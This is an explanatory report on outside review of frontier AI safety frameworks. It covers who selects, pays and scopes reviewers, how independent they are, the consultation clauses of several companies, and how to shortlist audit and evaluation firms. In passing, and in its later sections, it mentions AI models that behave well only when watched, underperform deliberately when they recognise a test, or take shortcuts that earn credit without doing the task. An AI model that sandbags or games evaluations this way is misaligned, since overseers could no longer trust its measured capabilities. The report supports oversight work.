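# Outside experts and auditors for frontier AI safety frameworks: who chooses them, who pays them and how independent they are

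## What outside review of a safety framework is, and the ways a reviewer can be chosen

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish the thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

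In an outside review, people who do not work for the company examine its safety framework or its conduct under that framework. The review can be anything from an afternoon's advice from a biologist to a signed audit opinion, so readers need to know which kind took place to judge how much weight to give it.

### What a framework contains, and why outsiders cannot check it

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a full framework into four parts, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. First, the company identifies the risks, ideally including some that nobody has listed yet. Second, it sets a risk tolerance (how much harm it will accept, and at what probability) and translates it into measurable indicators with thresholds. One indicator represents the level of risk, such as a model's score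 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and another represents the strength of the safeguards. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment. The third part is the safeguards themselves, such as security against theft of the model and filters on what users can get from it. The fourth is governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks the people making them.

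Actual frameworks fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. The frameworks' wording matters more to a reviewer than their scores, because most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps such as a pause, and nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that thresholds are often impossible to audit or to compare between companies, so a company can justify its own pace of release while claiming commitments much like its competitors'.

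Firm promises are hard to check too. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that the staff who carry out a framework have information that almost everyone else lacks, including the company's own board, senior managers and employees on other projects. Outsiders can spot a few breaches. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without the customary report on it. But only internal records show whether staff ran a test before or after the decision to release, and whether anyone overruled the result. Publishing all of those records would be a poor remedy, since many are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

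So a company with good safety practices and a thin framework can look worse than one with poor practices and a strong framework. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. Compliance is now also a legal matter in California, where SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million if they violate it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Yet there were still few outside checks of compliance in February 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised external audits.

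### Five kinds of review, in one example

Larkfield, an invented company, has a single rule in its safety framework. If a model scores above 60 per cent on a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting, Larkfield will not release it until a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the head of safety has signed the result. Its new model scores 64 per cent.

External expert input is advice that the company is free to reject. While drafting the rule, Larkfield asks two virologists about the threshold. One of them says 60 per cent is far too high, but Larkfield keeps it. Larkfield has done nothing improper, and it could later say truthfully that it "consulted outside experts", but the public would not learn from this what the experts advised or whether Larkfield followed their advice.

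A third-party assessment is testing or review of a model, a safeguard or a risk analysis by an outside organisation. Two weeks before Larkfield's planned release, for example, a testing group writes its own dangerous requests, sends them through the company's filter and finds that it stops 97 in 100. The testers report that figure, but what Larkfield does with it is outside their task. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, presents outside assessment as a complement to the company's internal teams, which first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice.

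A compliance review checks whether a company does what its own framework requires. The reviewer needs test logs, release records and interviews more than access to the model. Suppose Larkfield improved the filter until it stopped 99 requests in 100, released the model, and got the signature four days later. Larkfield would have broken its framework by releasing the model before getting the signature, even though the safeguard worked.

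An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, if followed, would be enough to manage the risk. A compliance review would have found no fault with Larkfield if the head of safety had signed on time. But a user can keep rephrasing a request to get past a filter that stops 99 per cent of requests. If each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. So the rule is weak even if Larkfield follows it faithfully. Homewood and colleagues keep the two reviews strictly separate, and anyone reading a favourable report should do the same, because a company can make compliance easy by promising little.

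An audit is a formal review against stated criteria that uses non-public information and reaches a conclusion others are meant to rely on. If an insurer wants to know whether to cover Larkfield, for example, the auditor writes down the criteria in advance, works through internal records by a set procedure and signs a conclusion that the insurer can use without repeating the work. An audit can assess compliance, adequacy or both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against outside standards. For them, a voluntary engagement can be an audit if it is rigorous and deep enough, whereas Homewood and colleagues tend to reserve "audit" for checks of legal duties and say "review" where a company measures itself against its own policy. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels for stating how much confidence an audit's conclusion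 deserves.

### Why internal audit is something else

Many large firms have an internal audit team that examines the firm's governance, risk management and controls. It reports directly to the board rather than to the managers it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an AI developer could set one up: staff it entirely with its own employees, put outside specialists under an in-house chief audit executive, or hire a provider for the whole job. Such a team is supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information and can work all year, so at Larkfield it might well have caught the late signature first.

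An internal audit team still does not count as a third party, because its duty is to the company's board. Brundage and colleagues grant that internal auditors have some independence from product teams, but consider that insufficient on its own for outsiders to rely on. Outsourcing the audit does not change this, since the outside firm still does the work for the board. Internal audit may be enough for a board that wants to know whether its managers follow the framework, but a customer or a government has no way of knowing what the board was told.

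### The parties to a review

Every review involves the company under review, the reviewer, someone who commissions the work and someone who pays for it. Commissioning means deciding that the review will happen and agreeing its terms. Homewood and colleagues include among the people who rely on the result the company's directors, managers and employees, as well as governments, the public, customers, developers who build on the company's models, and rival AI companies. Rivals belong on the list because some companies define acceptable risk by comparison with what competitors have already released. Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers.

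In the simplest arrangement, the company under review commissions and pays the reviewer. Nearly all problems with independence arise from this, because the company would prefer a favorable report and the reviewer usually has no contract with the parties that need an accurate one.

### Four ways of choosing a reviewer

The company may choose its reviewer freely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes current frameworks in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". A reviewer whom the company selects is called a solicited reviewer. Under free choice, the company also decides whether any review takes place and whether to use the same reviewer again. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on reviewers even when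 both sides act in good faith, because an organisation that depends on good relations for access to the next model has a reason to soften what it writes about the current one.

A law can require a review but let the company choose the reviewer. Illinois' SB 315 obliges large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the statute. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. The company can still look for the reviewer it expects to be most lenient, unless other rules prevent it.

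In a licensing system, a public authority approves a pool of reviewers and the company picks one from it. The licence can guarantee a minimum of competence and independence, and the authority can withdraw it for careless work, so reviewers have a reason to satisfy someone other than the client. But they still compete for the company's business. If the pool is large and some reviewers are stricter than others, the company keeps much of the freedom to pick a lenient one that it would have without licensing. With a very small pool, the company may have no real choice, and the authority may hesitate to withdraw a licence.

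Finally, a public authority can appoint the reviewer, either from its own staff or by assigning a private firm. The company then cannot choose the reviewer or replace one whose findings it dislikes. This is the strongest answer to the problem of selection, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough skilled people while the technology changes this fast, and they are wary of concentrating oversight in a single institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. That preference leaves open who should choose the auditor, since a public authority can appoint a private firm.

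### Choosing, paying and setting the scope

There are at least three powers over a reviewer's engagement, and different parties can hold them. People often call a reviewer "the company's" or "the government's", which suggests that one party holds them all. The arrangements below are invented.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield invites a university group that takes no fee | Larkfield | The university | Larkfield |
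| Larkfield hires an audit firm under a statute that lists what the audit must cover | Larkfield | Larkfield | The legislature |
| A ministry assigns an audit firm and sends Larkfield the bill | The ministry | Larkfield | The ministry |
| An insurer sends its own auditor before it sells Larkfield a policy | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |

Larkfield solicits the university group's review but does not pay for it. Larkfield can still influence the group, because it can decline to invite the group again. The firm that the ministry appoints is paid by Larkfield under an auditee-pays model, but Larkfield has little leverage over it because Larkfield must pay whatever the firm finds and has no say in the firm's next assignment. A fee does the most harm when the payer can also hire a different reviewer. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on fees that depend on the result necessary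 but insufficient, because the auditor may still want future work or continued access.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and large business customers as other possible sources of payment, without endorsing any of them yet. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. Pooling the money makes a reviewer's income less dependent on any one company, but it does not by itself determine who picks the reviewer.

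Scope gets less attention than money, but a narrow scope can undo the other two protections. If the terms cover only Larkfield's filter, a reviewer appointed by the ministry and paid by the taxpayer will test the filter, find that it works and never see the date on the signature. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company formally meet its commitments while the important risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as it proceeds.

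### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent in fact if neither the company's interests nor the reviewer's own distort the judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider who knew how the review was arranged would see no good reason to suspect such distortion. A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the other. A scrupulous auditor who earns most of her income from Larkfield may write exactly what she finds, but an insurer would still be right to hesitate before relying on her report. An appointed inspector on a public salary looks independent, but the hope of a job at Larkfield next year could influence the inspector's findings.

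People who rely on a review have to judge the reviewer's independence mostly by appearance, because they cannot observe the reviewer's reasoning. The reviewer may not be able to report it accurately either, since the bias toward a client that Brundage and colleagues describe can be unconscious. If the parties disclose it, outsiders can see who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the terms covered and what other ties exist. Conflict-of-interest rules work on those facts. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes to guard against both the appearance and the reality of a conflict.

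## How companies seek expert advice on their frameworks and risk decisions

Asking for advice commits a company to very little. Larkfield broke no rule when it ignored the virologist who thought its threshold was far too high. A framework can limit some of that freedom by specifying when the company must consult experts, who chooses them and what the company must do with their advice. Most published frameworks leave all of this to the company. Anthropic's limits the company's discretion the most, but its one firm duty applies only under narrow conditions.

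### What companies agreed to in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mention outsiders in three passages. Under the commitments, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" when they assess risk. They should set their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They should also explain how, if at all, governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing a model's risks, judging whether the company's safety framework is adequate and checking that the company follows it.

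A company that consults nobody can keep the last promise by saying so, because the promise includes the words "if at all". The commitment is still useful because it distinguishes between advice on a model, advice on the framework and checks on the company's conduct. A company that writes only "we work with external experts" has not explained its practice on any of the three.

### How five frameworks word it

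| Company and date of text | What outside experts do | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Comment on draft risk reports; publish reviews of finished ones | Comments "usually"; reviews compulsory if two conditions hold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Give an opinion on the evidence about a model | Option |
| Google DeepMind, as Charnock and colleagues quoted it in 2026 | Evaluate models | "As appropriate" |
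| Meta, February 2025 | Help work out how someone could misuse a model | Where Meta thinks it necessary |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Take part in capability evaluations | Where Microsoft thinks it appropriate |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five editions between February and July 2026. Newer editions may have replaced the 2025 texts in the table, so a reviewer should check a text's date before relying on any clause.

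In all five, the company picks the experts. OpenAI's clause has the best timing. Its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that advises the leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient, may choose to get an independent opinion and weigh it with the other evidence before making a recommendation. Meta brings experts in much earlier, when they can still influence which dangers the company looks for, but they may never learn whether the finished model could assist with the attacks they helped imagine. The OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft clauses do not oblige the company to name its experts, publish their advice or respond to it.

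OpenAI consults experts more than its clause requires. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes panels of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They used a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI reported the exercise in the documents it published with both models. It asked the experts how much the model helps, but kept the decision about whether that much help is tolerable.

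### Anthropic's route from an option to a conditional duty

In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause on outside advice to its policy. The clause required the company to seek input from external experts while it developed and ran its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Before the final decision, the company "may also solicit external expert input". Consultation was therefore optional once Anthropic had results to act on, when an expert's objection would be most damaging to the company. Anthropic did not have to reveal whom it had asked or what they had said.

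Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, was a complete rewrite with a new section on external review. Outsiders review the Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out every three to six months how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The details below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July.

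Anthropic will "usually" seek feedback on a draft report from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". This is firmer than "may", but nobody outside can tell which reports were the exceptions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive any external feedback and decide whether to approve the report. They then send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. They are not required to send the external feedback, so an outside expert's objection to a draft could reach only the two executives.

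A full external review is more demanding. At least one outside organisation receives the report with almost nothing removed and writes a public commentary on its reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions in the public version. Anthropic must arrange this only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. It would cross that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation.

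Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because an outside reviewer adds most when the public cannot read the evidence. But Anthropic would not have to get outside review of a report on a highly capable model if it published nearly all of the report, even though few readers could assess the evidence without help. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its model meets the first condition. The second is better protected, because the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if the executives disagree.

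The Trust can also bypass both conditions. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, Anthropic has had to carry out an external review whenever the Trust requests one, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. However, the review may be private, and approving reviewers gives the Trust less control than selecting them would. Anthropic still proposes the names, so these remain solicited reviewers.

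The policy requires reviewers to have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and to know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or watched. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on work with Anthropic and similar companies, though an organisation that gets most of its income from AI companies could still qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The criteria do not mention former employment at Anthropic, and none of them applies to the "trusted external parties" who comment on drafts.

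Timing is the weakest part of the arrangement because, for now, the review can change the next decision more easily than the one it examines. Reviewers get the report after the two executives have approved it and within a week of when the board and the Trust do. Anthropic asks for their commentary within another 30 days, so it can arrive five weeks after the board first saw the report, when the public models the report covers are already in use. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review done before the board's and may require that later.

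The policy also lists what reviewers should address, including recommendations for reducing risk, but it does not require Anthropic to respond. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, welcomes Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy's external review could reduce that reliance, though Anthropic calls the review an experiment.

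Some useful advice was unsolicited. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers told the company that its research threshold was ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive, which is a much lower bar. Anthropic chose the first meaning and published the correction 37 days after the original. By the autumn, that definition was central to a dispute.

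### The August 2026 report as a trial of the rule

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Anthropic also sought an outside view from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic, its models had not crossed the research threshold, so its policy required a review of the report only if the Trust asked for one.

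METR published two reviews. For one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The company removed nothing and the reviewers' conclusions did not change, but the policy lets reviewers in a full external review publish anything that is not confidential. A veto is incompatible with that rule, so this review does not count as the procedure the policy describes.

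For the second, deeper review, METR had access to internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed.

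The disagreement affects whether Anthropic must consult outside experts. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August Anthropic put the acceleration of its progress at "less than a factor of 2", and that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Taken literally, 1.97 supports Anthropic, but METR's estimate for October ranged from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below 2. When the evidence is this uncertain, whoever decides whether the threshold has been met also decides, in effect, whether an outside review is compulsory.

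Anthropic voluntarily gave METR a substantial reply on the day the second review appeared, in a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post, in which McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on how the company is doing against its policy.

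Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" reach the threshold, so the sequence alone does not prove that METR changed anyone's mind. In a document published with its newest model, Mythos 5.2, and dated the day before the filing, Anthropic stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the statement in the filing.

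External review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on a trend and on future models. This leaves it unclear whether the next Risk Report needs outside review. Read strictly, the rule might not require it, because the report might cover no highly capable model, though on a looser reading the duty already applies. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

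### OpenAI's review of its gpt-oss method

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. A company cannot recall such models, so OpenAI first tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss (trained it further) for harmful biological and cyber tasks and tested whether it reached "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for strong safeguards.

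OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise this method instead of repeating it, because the experiments needed infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the large AI companies. This is a reasonable argument, since a laboratory without the computing power to retrain a large model would have produced a weaker attack, which would be poor evidence about the worst case. However, it meant that the reviewers depended on experiments that OpenAI had run.

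OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the technical document published with the release, names the reviewers as METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the research paper, along with unpublished details of the training data, the method and the software around the model during tests. They also questioned the paper's authors for an hour. Over several weeks they submitted 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones.

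Some of the changes affected the experiments. OpenAI added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures and built a new test of that skill from questions the model could not have seen in training. It also replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger supporting software. Other changes only clarified the paper, for example on the costs an attacker would face.

The model card also gives reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

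- Reviewers wanted to drop ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, because some questions contained errors and a low score could not rule out danger. OpenAI accepted the criticism but kept the test, since so few informative ones exist that it would otherwise have leaned on a single replacement.
- They asked OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests, found small gains and went no further.
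- They wanted a comparison with closed models in which refusals did not depress the closed models' scores. OpenAI replied that replacing refusals with answers from helpful-only versions had typically raised scores by no more than 5 per cent.

Readers can dispute each of these answers. The second is the least satisfying, because small gains on some tests do not guarantee small gains on the rest, and the exercise was meant to find the worst case. But readers have enough information to raise that objection, which is rare in published accounts of expert advice.

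OpenAI says that it provided rationales for the items it did not adopt, but the model card does not go through the eight less urgent recommendations that, by the figures, it declined. The reviewers were advising on how to measure the risk, and OpenAI did not ask them whether it should release the model.

### How bad consultation shows in a published document

Readers can check whether a company consulted experts late by comparing the date the experts received the evidence with the date the company made its decision. If a document gives only the first date, or neither, the advice may have come too late to matter. Changes a company made to its work on the experts' advice are better evidence of timely consultation than dates. OpenAI added training data and built a new test on its reviewers' advice, which it could not have done if the experiments had already been closed. Anthropic's policy shows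 the order in advance, with the full review coming after executive approval.

It is harder to detect when a company has chosen sympathetic experts, because it can do so without being dishonest. Managers call people they know, who tend to share the company's assumptions. Warning signs include unnamed "trusted" advisers and documents that quote only approval. If the experts are named, outsiders can look up their past employers and published views, but they still can't tell who else the company approached. For example, if Larkfield consulted eight virologists and named only the three who liked its threshold, reporting the total would show readers that five had been left out.

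When a company has no duty to reply to experts' advice, the public record is usually a sentence such as "we incorporated feedback from external experts", which could be true even if the company made only a trivial correction. The gpt-oss model card is more informative because it gives the total number of recommendations, the number adopted and the reviewers' own ranking of urgency. Without that ranking, a company could adopt the 11 easiest of 22 recommendations and report the same proportion. Even these figures come from the company, so it helps if the experts may publish their own list. OpenAI requires its outside assessors to get written approval before they publish, so their silence doesn't show that they agree.

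### Rewriting an optional clause

An if-then commitment names a condition in advance and states what the company will do when it occurs. Anthropic's old clause, under which it "may also solicit external expert input" before a final decision, has neither a condition nor a consequence. Larkfield could adopt this instead:

> If a model scores above a capability threshold or within ten percentage points of it, or if a member of the assessment team objects in writing to the team's conclusion, Larkfield will send the full assessment to three outside experts before anyone decides on release. The independent directors will choose the experts, who will have ten working days to respond. When it releases the model, Larkfield will publish the experts' names, how many experts it approached, their advice and its answer to each recommendation, and will mark every redaction. If fewer than three experts respond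 in time, Larkfield will need the independent directors' approval to release the model.

Larkfield's model scored 64 per cent against a threshold of 60, so the first condition applies without anyone having to interpret it. A company could easily manipulate the score by choosing a lenient test or making little effort to bring out what the model can do, so a written objection from a single employee also starts the process. Neither condition depends on management concluding that its own model is dangerous. The last sentence addresses the excuse that no expert was available, which a company could use under wording such as "when available and feasible". The numbers are illustrative, and a company with a noisier test would need a wider margin than ten points.

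The stricter clause has drawbacks. Ten working days is a long time in a competitive release schedule, and few people understand both virology and AI evaluation. Some biosecurity experts will not want their names next to a discussion of weapons, so Larkfield might have to name them only to its directors and publish their advice anonymously. Experts may also write more cautiously for publication than they would speak in private. Larkfield also would not have to follow the advice. It could still keep its threshold at 60 per cent, but it would have to publish the virologist's objection and its reasons for rejecting it.

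## How companies choose a third party to test models or check compliance

An expert such as a virologist can give useful advice in an afternoon, but testing a model or checking a company's compliance takes longer and requires confidential material, so the company has to choose an organisation and sign a contract with it. It makes sense to define the question first, then list the organisations that could answer it, check their expertise and security, and agree terms last. A company that starts with a firm it already knows may ask only the questions that firm can answer.

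### Defining the question

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessments by purpose. For confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine whether the results support the conclusion that a model is safe. For robustness, they apply their own methods or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. For supplementation, they provide skills or staff the developer lacks, for example by designing a test in a specialised field. Assessors who supplement a company's work help produce its assessment, so their involvement does not count as a check on it.

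A third party asked to confirm a company's test result can rerun the test or review its method, and each approach can miss errors that the other would catch. If Larkfield asked an outside team to rerun its virology test, the team might reproduce the score of 64 per cent exactly without noticing that the questions cover textbook knowledge instead of laboratory troubleshooting. Someone reviewing the method would probably notice that, but could miss a scoring script that marks correct answers wrong, because that kind of error only shows up when somebody runs the test.

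OpenAI describes three forms of external testing: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and panels of specialists who try the model on their own problems. It used the last two in its consultations on gpt-oss and GPT-5. In an independent evaluation, an outside laboratory applies its own methods to an early version of a model and reaches its own conclusion. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

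None of this is a compliance review, and the Forum's report explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. A company could follow both accounts and commission excellent tests without anyone checking whether it released the model before the head of safety signed off.

A testing question also needs to be more precise than "is the model dangerous?" OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. The answers depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A fair comparison needs the same harness, or small set of harnesses, for every model, while a worst-case estimate needs the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build.

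In a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. If Larkfield hired a tester to rank its model against competitors on a modest fixed token budget, it would get a sound ranking but could badly underestimate the danger.

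### Six kinds of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of organisation that could carry out a compliance review. These include the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) and evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
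|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consultancies | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security auditors | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms score well because they specialise in checking large organisations. In 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500, and their clients include banks and defence bodies. They have set up responsible AI teams, but these do not usually work on frontier models. The firms might also turn the work down, since the market is small for them and a mistake could damage their reputation.

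Evaluation firms know how frontier models fail and already work with the companies that build them, but they are small and had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in May 2025. Consultancies such as McKinsey, like the Big Four, have experience with risk and confidential work, but they lack the Big Four's practice in formal checking.

AI audit firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI mostly examine products built on top of models rather than the models themselves, for instance under New York City's law on bias in automated hiring. Their usual clients need less security than a bank or a defence contractor, which explains their low rating in the last column. Security auditors are good at keeping secrets and probing technical systems, but have less experience of how companies make decisions.

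Law firms know how to run an internal investigation and question staff. In many countries, legal privilege can also protect their findings from disclosure. Homewood and colleagues count this as an advantage. It does benefit the company, but it could also keep the findings from an insurer or government that wants to rely on the review.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about whole categories of organisation, and one of the researchers works at METR, which belongs to a category they rated. The ratings are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist but a poor basis for choosing between two firms.

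The "low" rating for evaluation firms' experience of compliance reviews is the most out of date. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels. METR's deeper review of Anthropic's August 2026 report also gave it practice with internal records and staff interviews, on which compliance reviewers rely. METR did not check in either review whether Anthropic had followed its policy, so strictly speaking the gap in experience remains. Given the same work, the "medium" rating for handling sensitive information seems too low for METR, though not necessarily for smaller evaluators. A company should ask the accountants for recent evidence as well, since a large firm could easily have hired AI specialists since the comparison was made.

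Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested frontier models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. A rival has the skills and computing power that most evaluators lack, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. If each company expects the other to test its models next, both have a reason to be lenient.

### Larkfield's two questions

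Larkfield wants to know whether it followed its own rule before the release and whether its virology test accurately measures what the model can do.

A Big Four accounting firm is well suited to the compliance question. It would compare the dates on the release record and the signed approval and find that the signature came four days late. But it would probably accept the score of 64 per cent without checking it. An evaluation firm would ask how many attempts the model had at each question, which tools it could use and whether it had refused to answer some of them, and might conclude that the true figure is nearer 80 per cent. It might never ask for the release record, though, because reviewing approvals is not part of its normal work.

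Adding up the ratings does not help Larkfield choose. With three points for high, two for medium and one for low, the Big Four get 13 out of 15, the evaluation firms and security auditors get 11 each, and nobody else gets more than 10. But the Big Four are rated low on the expertise that half of Larkfield's problem requires, and their excellent reputation cannot make up for that. An AI audit firm is not rated low on any kind of expertise, but it has the weakest security, which matters because Larkfield's test results describe what a model knows about handling viruses.

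### Combining two firms

Between them, a Big Four firm and an evaluation firm have a "high" in every column. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour hybrids and describe three ways to set one up. The company can sign a separate contract with each firm, hire a consortium under a single contract, or hire a lead firm that subcontracts the rest.

Separate contracts would give Larkfield two reports, each signed by people who understand its contents, but both groups could miss a problem that neither was hired to check. The accountants might confirm that Larkfield tested a model in March, and the evaluators might approve that test, without either noticing that Larkfield changed the model in April. Larkfield would have to assign someone to connect the two reports, and it has little reason to look for such gaps.

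A consortium can assign that job in its contract and publish one conclusion. However, Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may not know which firm is responsible for what, and that shared responsibility can make it harder to fix any faults the review finds. If the conclusion later proved wrong, outsiders would also struggle to tell which firm was responsible, because each could blame the other.

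When a lead firm hires subcontractors, one organisation answers for the whole review. The Big Four routinely bring in specialists this way, which also makes the contracts cheaper to set up. But the evaluators' findings then reach the reader through accountants who may not fully understand them. If the evaluators write that the test "probably understates the model's ability by a wide margin", a cautious lead firm could reduce this to a remark about limitations. For Larkfield, a lead firm would still be the best of the three structures, as long as the contract lets the evaluators sign their own conclusion and requires the lead firm to print it unchanged.

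The ratings overstate how well a hybrid solves the security problem. Two firms working together can each supply expertise the other lacks, but a leak from the less secure firm does the same damage however secure the other is. The lead firm can limit this risk by keeping the documents on its own systems and showing the subcontractor only what it needs.

### Checking expertise and security

Once Larkfield has a shortlist of firms, their earlier reports are the best evidence of competence. Larkfield can also ask each firm about the faults that OpenAI lists as able to distort an evaluation. A model may find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task, refuse to answer, have been trained on the answers, or underperform because it recognises the test. Some problems are also broken, so nobody could solve them.

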